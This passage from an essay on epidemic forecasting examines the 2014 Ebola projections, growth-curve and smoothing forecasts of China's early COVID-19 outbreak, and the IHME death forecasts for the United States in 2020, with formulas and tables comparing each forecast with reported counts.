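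The WHO team's projection was furthest off for Guinea. R there had stayed near 1 from March to July and then rose in August, and the six-week average mostly reflected the rise. CDC had left Guinea out of its September projection because the counts there showed no clear pattern of growth, which seems the better choice.

CDC's error in Liberia grew from 9 per cent after 11 days to a factor of 28 after four months, roughly as the error formula for a changed growth rate implies. CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016) gives a final count of 28,616 cases for the epidemic, 24,802 of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The projection of 1.4 million is 56 times the total for those two countries, but it includes an allowance for unreported cases. The projection of 550,000 does not, so it is the fairer comparison with reported cases. The two countries' reported total on 20 January was between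 the 17,421 of late December and the final 24,802, so that projection was 22 to 32 times too high.

### Is a conditional projection a failure?

In a *Nature* news story, *Models overestimate Ebola cases*, Butler (2014) concluded that the models had failed to project the course of the outbreak. For example, Alessandro Vespignani's group at Northeastern University projected on 7 October that Liberia would have between 6,900 and 34,400 cases by 24 October. WHO had counted 6,535 by 25 October, below the bottom of that range. Vespignani answered that the projection was a worst case in which containment did not work. The ecologist Nick Golding told Butler that modellers had poor case counts and "essentially no data on interventions".

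Meltzer defended the projections by saying that their assumption of no change in control had not held. "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong," he told Popular Science in *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*. In the same article, Colin Brown of King's College London said that nobody knew what would have happened if the world had not stepped in. Meltzer also argued, in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, that the projections made people pay attention.

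Later accounts loosened this condition. The 2014 paper assumed that control would stay at its August level, with some patients already in treatment units. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) described the projection as what could happen if nothing were done to slow the spread. WFTV's *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026), a news report from the 2026 epidemic in Congo, describes the 1.4 million as a worst case "where nothing was done". Doing nothing would have been worse than the August status quo, so this wording makes the projection sound more cautious than it was.

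A projection that assumes no change in control can be wrong even if control doesn't change. Nobody can observe what would have happened in West Africa without a change, but the 2014 figures allow two partial checks.

The WHO team and CDC both assumed no change in control, yet for Liberia at the start of November the WHO team projected 9,890 cases and CDC projected 23,000. Some of the gap arises because CDC counted suspected cases. The rest comes largely from the growth rate, since the WHO team had Liberian cases doubling every 23.6 days and CDC had them doubling every 15 to 20. At most one of these projections can be right about what would have happened under unchanged control, and the number of cases that the response prevented depends heavily on which one it is.

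In Sierra Leone, more treatment and safer burials should have pushed the count below a no-change projection, but by 27 December it was 24 per cent above CDC's. Better reporting could explain the excess. By January 2015 CDC had cut its correction factor for Sierra Leone from 2.5 to 2.0, because field teams were finding a larger share of cases. Multiplying the projection by 2.5 and the reported count by 2.0 gives 19,000 projected and 18,800 actual cases, which are practically the same. Either the aid had made little difference in Sierra Leone by then, or the original projection was too low. The correction factors are rough judgements, so this is only weak evidence against the claim that both countries escaped a correctly projected disaster.

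### When growth slowed in Liberia

In Liberia, where the projections overshot the most, weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, according to CDC's January update. The WHO team put the average incubation period at 11.4 days and the average time from first symptoms to notification in Liberia at 6 days, so a case reported in mid-September usually came from an infection in late August. New infections had therefore stopped rising at about the time CDC's data ended, more than three weeks before either group published its projections.

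This also weakens the accuracy check in CDC's paper. Its comparison with reported cases came 11 days after the last Liberian data, well within the reporting lag.

The date of the peak is uncertain because overloaded clinics and laboratories miss cases. In its *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* of 1 October 2014, WHO recorded a second week of falling new cases across the region but warned of under-reporting. Other evidence suggests that the decline in Liberia was real. In *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014) examined treatment unit admissions and laboratory tests in Montserrado County, which contains the capital, Monrovia, and about half of Liberia's cases. In late October, patients filled only 80 of the 250 beds at a large treatment centre in Monrovia, Butler reported.

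The large foreign aid commitments came too late to have stopped the growth. In mid-September the three countries had about 610 beds for the 995 patients known to need care in a single week, and Meltzer and colleagues described the American and international pledges as recent. Aid may have sped up the decline afterwards. Washington and Meltzer estimated that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October, about a seventh of the gap between CDC's projection and the reported count. They also credited care in community settings. Their estimates came from EbolaResponse, so any error in its assumptions about transmission would affect them too.

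Earlier local control and people's own caution are more likely to have caused the turn. Weekly cases in Lofa County, once the worst-hit area, fell from hundreds in August to four in the first week of November, according to Scientific American. In its January update, CDC credited treatment beds and work with communities there. A change in behaviour could have had a large effect, because in CDC's model, careful isolation at home with a safe burial prevents nearly as many infections as a treatment bed.

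CDC's projection assumed no change in community behaviour, so a change in how families nursed the sick and buried the dead would break that condition. The WHO team's condition covered only control measures. If families changed these practices without any new control measure, the WHO team's condition still held and its projection for Liberia was too high.

### How to test for a self-defeating forecast

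For the projections to have helped prevent the cases they forecast, the published number must have led officials to do more than the cases alone would have. Their decisions must then have led to more isolation or safer burials, which must have reduced infections. Any of these steps could have failed, and the dates of events can rule some of them out.

Reported cases in Liberia lagged changes on the ground by about 17 days. Even if the projections published on 23 September had changed conditions the next day, reported cases would have begun to show it around 10 October. Growth had stopped about three weeks before that, so the projections did not end Liberia's exponential growth. CDC does report a notable decline from mid-October, and the response may have contributed to that.

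The timing in Sierra Leone fits a self-defeating forecast better, because cases there peaked in mid-November at about 750 a week and then stayed around 500. But a self-defeating forecast should end up higher than the actual case count, and CDC's was still below it in late December.

The main evidence on whether the projections influenced officials is Meltzer's own account. His paper mentions some commitments, so those came before publication, but officials may have seen the figures early because CDC is a government agency. Budget records and meeting minutes could show whether anyone asked for more beds because of the projections of 550,000 or 1.4 million cases.

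A stronger test of the aid's effect would compare counties. If new treatment units caused the decline, cases should have started falling in roughly the order in which the counties' units opened, after allowing for the lag. But the same order could appear even if the beds had no effect, because agencies send beds first to the places with the most deaths, where people also have the most reason to become careful. A county where cases started falling before its beds opened would be more informative, because the beds could not have caused that decline.

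A hopeful forecast can also prove wrong because people relax control efforts in response. When Liberia's cases levelled off, Bruce Aylward, who coordinated WHO's Ebola work, said he was "terrified" that people would think the problem was going away.

### Did models with interventions do better?

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling studies. Many of the models represented control measures explicitly, but that did not guarantee a better forecast. Butler describes two models published in October 2014 that were meant to separate the effects of different measures, and neither predicted the slowdown in Liberia. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* forecast that the epidemic would worsen and not peak by the end of 2014, and found that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough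 to halt it.

*Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* (Drake, Kaul and colleagues, 2015) used a model in which hospital admission, infection of health workers and safe burial could change over time. With information up to mid-October, a month after the reported peak, it was still unclear whether even 99 per cent hospitalization at the planned capacity would contain the epidemic. Data from October and November considerably narrowed the range of possible outcomes, but the outcome still depended heavily on how individuals behaved.

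Some models did pick up the slowdown in Liberia. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the* (2015) reports that a wide range of trajectories fitted the early data about equally well, but that with an added correction factor, the best-fitting versions correctly forecast both the slowdown in Liberia and the continued growth in Sierra Leone through November. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, updated their six-week forecasts every week and saw some evidence of slower growth in Liberia by the end of October. Frequent refitting helps once a change appears in the case counts, but it gives no advance warning. As late as 20 November, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, reported that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

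CDC refitted EbolaResponse to counts up to 27 December and projected cases to 20 March 2015, this time giving a range as well as a no-change figure. For the lower bound, it moved 10 per cent of unisolated patients into isolation every 30 days, and for the upper bound it moved patients out of isolation. CDC based the 10 per cent on Lofa County, where average daily cases fell by 20 per cent in about a week in October, and halved that figure so as not to overestimate future change. The no-change figure for Sierra Leone was 15,700 cases, more than the 14,124 the country had reported by the end of the epidemic. The lower bound for Guinea was 4,600, also above its final count of 3,814.

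## Growth-curve forecasts of the first COVID-19 outbreak in China

Both Ebola projections of September 2014 extrapolated exponential growth, and both were too high for Liberia, where growth had slowed. Over the next few years Gerardo Chowell, an epidemiologist at Georgia State University, and several collaborators worked on curves in which growth can slow from the first weeks. These curves still leave out policy. In February 2020 Chowell's team fitted three of them to the coronavirus outbreak in China and forecast its next 15 days.

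### Curves that grow more slowly than an exponential

The generalized-growth model adds one parameter, p, to the exponential equation:

C′ = rC^p,

where C is again the cumulative number of cases and p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 1 this is ordinary exponential growth. At p = 0.5 the daily number of new cases rises by about the same amount each day, and at p = 0 it does not rise at all.

Dividing both sides by C shows why growth slows when p is below 1. The proportional growth rate is C′/C = r/C^(1−p), which shrinks as cases accumulate. With p = 0.5 it halves every time the total quadruples, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. The parameter r is then no longer a daily percentage. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, give the solution,

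C(t) = (r(1−p)t + C0^(1−p))^(1/(1−p)),

which is a power of time.

Setting p only slightly below 1 greatly reduces the case total within weeks. With one initial case and r = 0.4, the total after 15 days is 403 with p = 1 and 217 with p = 0.96. After 30 days it is about 163,000 with p = 1 and 18,000 with p = 0.96. Chowell and Viboud simulated outbreaks with p = 0.96, fitted an exponential to the first 15 days and forecast the next 15. The forecasts quickly overshot the simulated cases.

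The generalized-growth curve never peaks, so forecasters need something else once an epidemic starts to turn. The generalized logistic model adds the brake of the logistic curve, C′ = rC^p(1 − C/K), where K is the final size. The Richards model keeps early growth exponential and changes the brake:

C′ = rC(1 − (C/K)^a).

When a = 1, this is the logistic curve. A smaller a slows growth earlier and lengthens the decline. As a falls from 1 towards zero, the total at the peak falls from half of K towards 37 per cent of K, and the curve approaches the Gompertz curve, which forecasters fitted to Ebola in 2026. The generalized Richards model uses both p and a.

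None of these parameters measures a particular cause. Chowell and Viboud cite cautious behaviour and the uneven spread of contacts across places as reasons for slow growth, and steadily tightening control would also bring p below 1. Their estimates of p for individual districts in the West African Ebola epidemic ranged from near 0.1 to nearly 1. The fitted p can therefore reflect the effect of a policy, but extending the curve then assumes that growth will keep slowing by the same formula.

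### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, 2001

In 2001 foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of livestock, reached 2,026 British farms. In *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017) fitted the curves to 10 days of reports and then to longer periods. With 10 to 15 days of data, the confidence interval for p ran from about 0.5 to 1, so the reports fitted both exponential growth and a fixed daily increase. With 20 days or more, p was about 0.6, and exponential growth no longer fitted.

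Shanafelt and colleagues think that bans on moving livestock and the nationwide cull both probably slowed the epidemic. The timing fits the bans better than the cull. The government approved the cull of farms next to infected ones on 27 March, six days after the peak, so that cull cannot explain slow growth in February and early March. The national movement ban began on 23 February, about 17 days into the data, but even that seems too late to have lowered p by day 20, because infections take time to show up in reports. Some of the slowing probably came from the way the disease spread between neighbouring farms.

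During the rise, ten-day forecasts from the generalized-growth model matched the reports well, while those from an exponential model got progressively worse. After the peak, Shanafelt and colleagues switched to the generalized Richards model, which worked until about day 70 and then missed a long tail of about three reports a day. They knew when the peak had come, but a forecaster in March 2001 would have had to guess when to switch.

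### The forecasts of 5 to 9 February 2020

China locked down Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, on 23 January 2020, and the last city in Hubei followed on 27 January. Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China*, made new forecasts each day from 5 to 9 February, for 5, 10 and 15 days ahead. They had only 15 to 19 daily case totals, starting on 22 January, and fitted models separately for Hubei and the rest of China.

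Roosa and colleagues used the generalized logistic model, the Richards model and a sub-epidemic model, which adds up several overlapping generalized logistic curves. In the sub-epidemic model, each new wave starts when the one before passes a threshold, and the waves get smaller at a constant rate. For the prediction intervals, they simulated 200 noisy versions of each fitted curve, refitted the model to each version and drew 30 futures from every refit. All 6,000 futures follow the same equation, so the intervals leave out any change in conditions. The paper's last sentence does include the condition that "current mitigation efforts will continue".

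On 9 February the three models' average forecasts ranged from 7,409 to 7,496 further cases in Hubei within five days. All three models also showed the epidemic reaching saturation, both in Hubei and elsewhere. The outcomes below come from WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 14 February and the issues of 19 and 24 February. Each forecast range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models' averages.

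| Date | Hubei, forecast | Hubei, reported | Other provinces, forecast | Other provinces, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Feb | 34,509–34,596 | 36,602 (51,986 with clinical diagnoses) | 11,317–12,118 | 11,946 |
| 19 Feb | 36,854–37,230 | 61,682 | 11,549–13,069 | 12,598 |
| 24 Feb | 37,415–38,028 | 64,287 | 11,588–13,499 | 12,975 |

Outside Hubei, all three outcomes fell within the range of the models' forecasts. In Hubei, the 15-day forecast was about 40 per cent too low, mainly because the province changed what it counted as a case.

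### Hubei changes its case definition

Until 12 February Hubei counted a patient only after a positive laboratory test. It then began to include suspected patients whose chest images showed pneumonia. According to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*, the province lacked enough laboratory capacity. The official reason for the change, given in China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, was to get patients into standard treatment sooner. WHO recorded 14,840 new cases from Hubei overnight, 13,332 of them clinically diagnosed, but at first included only laboratory-confirmed cases in its own totals. On 19 February China announced a return to the earlier criteria, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *Basic reproduction number and predicted trends of coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*.

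Roosa and colleagues stated that their forecasts depended on mitigation continuing, and it did. The forecasts also depended on the rule for counting cases staying the same. They did not include reporting in their stated condition, though they warned that testing capacity and reporting delays could affect the predictions.

The Hubei forecast was too low even under the old case definition. Laboratories confirmed 9,502 further cases there in the five days to 14 February, about 27 per cent more than forecast. According to WHO, the laboratory-confirmed total on 15 February was 37,884, already above the forecast for 19 February. Some of this excess may also be due to measurement, because China's National Health Commission called for large-scale screening of suspected patients on 12 February and laboratories may have been clearing a backlog. The counts alone are not enough to determine how much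 of the excess was new infection.

Roosa and colleagues then stopped forecasting Hubei and, in *Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China* (2020), used data up to 13 February to forecast two other badly affected provinces. New cases there had slowed after 6 February, but the team worried that changes to the case definition had caused some of the slowdown. They therefore directed readers to the sub-epidemic model, which allowed for another small wave.

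That caution turned out to be unnecessary. China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria, but *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* links only the Hubei change to an abrupt jump in case counts. For Zhejiang, the sub-epidemic model forecast 354 further cases by 23 February, and the lowest of the three forecasts was 44. WHO's figures imply that there were 60. For Guangdong, the models forecast 65 to 81 further cases, and the province reported 101, well inside the prediction intervals.

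### Why the curves could do without a policy term

By 9 February, Wuhan had been locked down for 17 days. Infections took about ten days to appear in the counts, so many of the latest cases came from infections after the lockdown began. The slowdown was therefore already in the data, and the curves only had to extend it. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Outbreak analysis with a logistic growth model shows COVID-19 suppression dynamics*, found that the daily rise in reported cases peaked about ten days after the measures began.

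The effect appeared earlier outside Hubei than in Wuhan. *Risk estimation and prediction of the transmission of coronavirus disease-2019 (COVID-19)* estimates that the reproduction number outside Hubei was below 1 from 31 January. In Wuhan it fell below 1 on 6 February among laboratory-confirmed cases and on 8 February among clinically diagnosed ones, according to *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases*.

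This difference of about a week helps explain why the forecasts did better outside Hubei. The generalized logistic estimate of K outside Hubei was 13,734 on 5 February and 13,826 on 9 February, while the estimate for Hubei fell from 68,730 to 38,134 over the same four days. The 95 per cent intervals for the two Hubei estimates, 48,730 to 104,110 and 37,198 to 39,251, do not overlap. Each interval reflected how well the curve fitted the data available that day, and was a poor guide to how far the estimate would move as more data came in.

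By late May Hubei had reported 68,135 cases, almost exactly the estimate that the team had moved away from after 5 February. The match looks like luck, because the estimate came from laboratory-confirmed cases, while the final total includes many clinical diagnoses.

China also kept its restrictions in place throughout the 15 days. If it had lifted them in mid-February, the forecasts would probably have become too low after about one reporting lag.

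### Containment as an explanation of slow growth

Maier and Brockmann (2020), in *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China*, attributed the shape of the curve to containment. From 24 January to 9 February, confirmed cases in Hubei rose roughly as time to the power 2.3, and in the other badly affected provinces the power was about 2.1.

A single cut in contacts cannot produce this shape, because growth stays exponential at a lower rate. Maier and Brockmann assumed instead that people keep withdrawing from contact day after day. In the notation of the SIR model, with S and I as shares of the population, their equations for susceptible and infectious people are

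S′ = −βSI − κ0·S

I′ = βSI − γI − κ0·I − κI.

κ0 is the daily rate at which everyone, healthy or infected, withdraws from contact, and κ is the extra rate at which the authorities isolate patients with symptoms. Infections grow at the rate βS − γ − κ0 − κ, which falls every day as S shrinks.

Maier and Brockmann set R0 without containment at 6.2 and the infectious period at 8 days, which gives β = 0.775 and γ = 0.125 per day. If, for illustration, κ0 is 0.05 and κ is 0.1, the growth rate starts at 0.50 a day, falls to about 0.20 after ten days and reaches zero after three weeks, although few people have caught the disease by then.

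The model, fitted to data from before 12 February, levelled off at 51,000 cases in Hubei and 12,600 elsewhere. By 28 March the provinces outside Hubei had reported 13,600 cases, so the forecast for them was 7 per cent too low. The generalized logistic and Richards curves of 9 February, which do not model how infection spreads, predicted final sizes of 13,826 and 13,374. Both were within 2 per cent of the 28 March count, although about 50 new cases a day were still coming in.

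Maier and Brockmann report an error of 4 per cent for Hubei after subtracting the clinically diagnosed cases of 12 February, but the error depends on how many cases are subtracted. Wuhan had 21,960 clinical diagnoses up to 24 February, according to the comparison of its two kinds of case. Subtracting those from Hubei's total of 67,800 leaves about 45,800, which makes the model 11 per cent too high. Either way, the model came much closer than the three curves, though it had two more days of data.

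The good fit shows only that containment could have caused the slowdown. When Maier and Brockmann kept the isolation of patients but dropped the withdrawal of everyone else, the model fitted only if a very small part of the population was ever at risk. They accept that reporting delays, seasonal effects and differences between places may also have shaped the counts. *Harnessing peak transmission around symptom onset for non-pharmaceutical intervention and containment* explains the other provinces differently. Cases in nearly all of them grew exponentially, at a rate of about 0.3 per day, in the first week after the Wuhan lockdown, and most of that growth came from people arriving from Hubei. On that account, the end of travel from Hubei caused much of the slowdown there.

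The growth curves cannot settle the matter. Growth as time to the power 2.3 corresponds to p = 0.57 in the generalized-growth model, yet Roosa and colleagues estimated p at 0.99 for Hubei over nearly the same days. In their model, growth also slows as cases approach K, the final outbreak size, and the fit attributed almost all of the slowing to K. Between 5 and 9 February, the estimate of p rose from 0.92 to 0.99 while K nearly halved, so the change in one parameter was offsetting the change in the other.

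### World cases by exponential smoothing

Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, used exponential smoothing, a method that business forecasters apply to sales. It keeps running estimates of a series' current level and trend, and updates both with each new figure, giving older figures less and less weight. In their version, the trend is a daily growth factor. With level L and growth factor b, the forecast for h days ahead is L·b^h, which continues the most recent growth exponentially.

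They chose this version by judgement, even where a trend that adds a fixed number of cases a day scored better on a standard statistical criterion, because they thought it safer to forecast too many cases than too few. Every ten days, they published a ten-day forecast of cumulative world cases. They explicitly assumed that the data are accurate and that "past patterns (including precautionary measures) will continue to apply". The forecast and the outcome in the second row of the table are calculated from the error they report.

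| Data up to | Forecast for | Forecast | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Jan | 10 Feb | 209,000 | 43,000 | 388% too high |
| 10 Feb | 20 Feb | 81,000 | 75,000 | 7.7% too high |
| 20 Feb | 1 Mar | 83,000 | 88,000 | 6.2% too low |
| 1 Mar | 11 Mar | 112,000 | 127,000 | 12.1% too low |

Petropoulos and Makridakis say the first forecast was a good estimate of business as usual and failed because the world acted. They mention travel restrictions and two new hospitals in Wuhan, which opened on 3 and 8 February, too late to have prevented many of the cases reported by 10 February. The lockdown is a more likely explanation, and it was already eight days old when they made the forecast. In one sense, precautionary measures did continue. But the counts up to 31 January mostly reflected infections from before the lockdown, so the curve projected growth as if there were no lockdown.

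Their other explanation is that China was undercounting. The clinical diagnoses of 12 February show that it was, but adding all 13,332 of them to the count for 10 February would still leave the forecast nearly four times too high.

The small error in the second round is partly due to the new case definition. The data included clinically diagnosed cases, of which Hubei had added about 16,500 by mid-February. Without these, the case count would have been nearer 59,000 and the forecast up to 38 per cent too high. The error would probably have been smaller than that, since laboratories would have confirmed some of those patients by 20 February anyway.

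In the third and fourth rounds the forecasts were too low because a single world total combined two different epidemics, much as the national AIDS count had in 1990. According to WHO's reports, cases outside China rose from 924 on 19 February to 2,069 on 24 February, doubling about every four days. By then they were still under 3 per cent of the world total, which was growing slowly because China's outbreak was fading. Petropoulos and Makridakis acknowledge that the slowdown had suggested the virus would cause no serious problems outside China.

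All four outcomes fell inside the 90 per cent prediction intervals, but the intervals were too wide to be very useful. In the third round, the forecast was 83,000 cases and the upper end of the interval was about 600,000. Petropoulos and Makridakis forecast 210,000 cases for 21 March, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 1.19 million. Forecasting China and the rest of the world separately gave almost the same total, 207,000, with considerably less uncertainty.

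## The IHME death forecasts for the United States, March to May 2020

By late March 2020 the first wave in Wuhan was nearly over, giving forecasters a nearly complete epidemic curve, which Roosa and colleagues had lacked when they forecast China's outbreak. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) used the city's deaths as a template for American states. On 26 March it published forecasts of daily deaths in every state and of the hospital beds and ventilators that patients would need. It forecast 81,114 deaths nationally over about four months, with a range of 38,242 to 162,106. Three days later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House coronavirus task force, cited the model at a press briefing, and it soon became one of the most quoted in the country.

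### A bell curve for each state

IHME fitted its curve to cumulative deaths per head, adjusted for the age of each population. Its technical appendix, *Appendix B*, gives the equation as

D(t) = (p/2) · (1 + erf(α(t − β))),

where erf is the error function,

erf(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ exp(−τ²) dτ.

The error function climbs from −1 to 1, so D climbs from 0 to p in an S shape. Time t counts the days since a place passed 0.31 deaths per million. The level p is the death rate at the end of the epidemic, α sets how sharply deaths rise, and β is the day on which daily deaths peak. (Here β is a date, unlike the transmission rate β of the SIR model.) Daily deaths are the slope of D,

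D′(t) = (pα/√π) · exp(−α²(t − β)²),

which is the same bell curve that Farr's law produces.

Early deaths do not determine the peak of such a curve, just as early cases do not determine the peak of a logistic curve, so IHME estimated the peak date from places where deaths had already peaked. It gave each place a social-distancing score based on the number of days between the threshold and government orders on schools, non-essential businesses, staying at home and travel. In one version, a day with one order in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.33, and a day with three or four as zero. IHME combined this delay with the time between Wuhan's closure and its peak, and scaled the result so that Wuhan scored 1.

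The model calculated the peak day, β, by multiplying the score by a number estimated from places that had already passed their peak. A state that spent ten days with only its schools closed had 6.7 days of delay in its score, so the model predicted a later peak for it than for a state that closed everything at once. Some versions of the model instead used the score to adjust p, the final death rate.

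At first Wuhan was the only place past its peak in IHME's data. On 5 April IHME (2020) added seven regions of Italy and Spain. IHME explained in an update quoted by National Review that deaths in those regions had peaked sooner after distancing began than in Wuhan. The forecast peaks in several American states therefore moved earlier. By mid-April IHME was using data from 19 places. From 17 April it also weighted each type of distancing order by how much it had reduced people's movements, as measured by mobile phone data.

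The model had a policy term, unlike a fit that ignores policy entirely. But that term was a score that counted only the days before a state's orders took effect, so a modeller could not use it to represent the state lifting them.

### What the forecasts assumed about policy

IHME explicitly assumed that every measure already in place would stay in place and that any missing ones would be introduced within a set period. According to *Appendix B*, that period was 7 days in forecasts before 17 April and 21 days from then on.

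IHME's other statements do not quite agree with this. Aleksandr Aravkin, a mathematician at IHME, gives 21 days for the whole period from 26 March to the end of April. IHME (2020) said in its press release of 17 April that the model no longer assumed any future changes in distancing orders. The assumed end date for distancing also varied. It was the end of May in IHME's release of 5 April, but three days later CNN's *US coronavirus predictions are shifting. Here's why* (2020) reported that the updated model kept distancing in place until August.

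Gregory Roth of IHME told CNN that the model assumed states without orders would impose them within a week of each run. Each update therefore moved the assumed date later for any state that still had no order. Brown, Cavanaugh and colleagues pointed out in *Critique of the IHME Model for COVID-19 Projections*, written for Iowa's health department, that IHME's page for Iowa listed distancing as not implemented while the projection assumed it in full.

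This goes further than the status quo condition, because IHME assumed that policy would become stricter and then stay strict for about two months. The public heard little about these assumptions. NPR's *5 Key Facts Not Explained In White House COVID-19 Projections* (2020) found that officials discussed IHME's results on 31 March without mentioning the assumptions. The federal distancing guidelines ran only to 30 April, a month earlier than IHME assumed. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, told NPR that easing at the end of April would bring a significant rebound, and he repeated the warning on television on 12 April, as Axios (2020) reported.

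### Why deaths had to fall as fast as they rose

The formula for daily deaths depends on t only through the square of t − β, so the curve gives the same number of deaths ten days after the peak as ten days before it. At the peak, D is p/2, so half of all deaths are still to come. For a place thought to have just peaked, the curve's final toll is therefore twice the deaths so far.

IHME's national forecast of 17 April roughly fits this rule. It put the peak at 2,481 deaths on 15 April and the total by 4 August at 60,308. The toll had passed 14,000 on 8 April, and another week at about 2,000 deaths a day would bring it to nearly 30,000 by the peak, about half the forecast total.

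As under Farr's law, the growth rate falls by the same amount in every period. The rate is −2α²(t − β), so the percentage decreases after the peak match the increases before it.

A single curve with IHME's peak and total has α = 0.073. The table compares this curve with a steady decline of 2 per cent a day from the same peak.

| Date | Growth rate per day, bell curve | Daily deaths, bell curve | Daily deaths, steady 2% decline |
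|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 0 | 2,481 | 2,481 |
| 25 April | −0.11 | 1,458 | 2,031 |
| 5 May | −0.21 | 296 | 1,663 |
| 15 May | −0.32 | 21 | 1,362 |
| 25 May | −0.43 | less than 1 | 1,115 |

IHME's published national forecast declined more slowly than this single curve because it summed state curves with different peak dates. The single curve shows what the formula produces for any one place.

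In the SIR model, the growth rate stays constant as long as policy and behaviour do not change and nearly everyone is still susceptible, so measures that stay in force would be expected to produce the steady decline. Murray roughly guessed that at least 95 per cent of Americans would still be susceptible in June. Infections also cannot decline faster than the recovery rate. Dehning and colleagues estimated that rate at 0.12 a day for Germany, which would limit the steady decline to 12 per cent a day even if transmission almost stopped. The bell curve in the table starts to fall faster than that on the twelfth day after the peak.

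How fast deaths rise in a place depends on how the virus spread before people stayed at home, and how fast they fall depends on how well staying at home worked. There is no reason to expect the two speeds to match, but the curve uses the same α for both.

IHME noticed that many real peaks were wider or more lopsided than a bell curve. From 17 April, for places with at least 18 days of data, it fitted a weighted sum of 13 copies of the curve, with peaks two days apart, centred on the estimated peak. Such a sum can have a flat top, but its last copy peaks 12 days after the centre, and from then on the sum falls at least as fast as that copy. The change could therefore delay the steep decline by up to 12 days but not make it gradual.

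### The forecast of 60,000 deaths

The ranges below are IHME's 95 per cent intervals. The figures come from IHME's releases, CNN, the World Economic Forum (2020) and KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, which first appeared in the health publication STAT.

| Published | US deaths forecast by August | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
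| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431–136,401 |
| 8 April | 60,415 | – |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188–175,965 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| 29 April | 72,400 | 59,300–114,200 |
| 4 May (new model) | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
| 20 May (new model) | 143,357 | 115,378–207,364 |

By 3 May the country had reported 67,682 deaths, according to The Week's *Trump's rosy COVID-19 predictions*, more than either of the 60,000 forecasts had predicted for the whole period to August. The toll passed the forecast of 29 April about a week after IHME published it. It reached 107,000 by the end of May and about 156,000 by 4 August. The ranges of 26 March and 13 April included the August figure, but those of 5, 17 and 29 April did not.

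Reopening could not explain the excess by 3 May. People reached hospital about ten days after infection in Pellis and colleagues' British data, and IHME put the average time from hospital to death at 8 days. Deaths at the start of May therefore came mostly from infections in mid-April. Roth had said on 8 April that no part of the United States had yet relaxed its distancing. Legal Planet's *The White House Thinks Coronavirus Models Are Too Negative* (2020) likewise predicted that the relaxations would not fully affect death rates until late May.

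Americans do not seem to have been ignoring the rules in mid-April either. When IHME cut its forecast total on 17 April, one reason it gave was phone data showing that people had reduced their movement more, and earlier, than its model had predicted, especially in the South. New York City's decision in mid-April to add presumed COVID-19 deaths accounts for some of the excess, probably several thousand deaths. The rest seems to come from the shape of the forecast curve. From 3 May to the end of the month, deaths averaged about 1,400 a day, close to the average implied by the steady decline in the table.

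### Testing the forecasts one day ahead

The best-known figure against the IHME model, that 70 per cent of states fell outside its 95 per cent intervals, comes from *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020). The University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths "poorly predicted" by IHME model* (2020) publicized it on 14 April. The paper tested forecasts made one day ahead. Reported deaths should have fallen outside the interval in about 5 per cent of states, but they did so in 73 per cent for 30 March, 67 per cent for 31 March, 76 per cent for 1 April and 51 per cent for 2 April.

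The reporting lag rules out policy changes as the cause of these misses. They probably occurred partly because the early intervals covered uncertainty about the smooth curve but not the daily scatter in reported deaths. On Monday 30 March, 47 per cent of states reported fewer deaths than the interval allowed, and on Tuesday 51 per cent reported more. Late reporting after a weekend would produce this kind of scatter. Readers argued over the weekend effect in the comments on *Hey, let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, and one suspected problems in IHME's data.

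In early April IHME changed how it calculated the intervals. It withheld the most recent days of each place's data, forecast them, and measured how the errors varied with the amount of data used in the fit and the number of days ahead being forecast. Coverage of the next-day forecasts then rose to between 74 and 100 per cent for the rest of April. Marchant and colleagues attribute the rise to much wider intervals, as the accuracy of the central forecasts did not improve and may have got worse.

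The new method had two weaknesses that matter over longer horizons. IHME used the scatter of past errors but not their average, so if its curves were consistently too low, its intervals would be centred too low as well. The past errors also all came from weeks when governments were tightening their rules or holding them steady, so they contained no information about what happens when rules are relaxed.

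### The critics and IHME's replies

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) published their objections to the model in *Caution Warranted* on the same day as the Sydney release. They wrote that it was a statistical model with "no epidemiologic basis" and might suffer from the same fallacy as Farr's law. They thought the assumption that distancing works equally well everywhere was probably wrong. The few complete death curves came from places that had controlled the virus early, such as China, which had imposed its restrictions after only 17 recorded deaths. Readers were also treating the upper end of IHME's range as a worst case, although the whole range assumed strict distancing.

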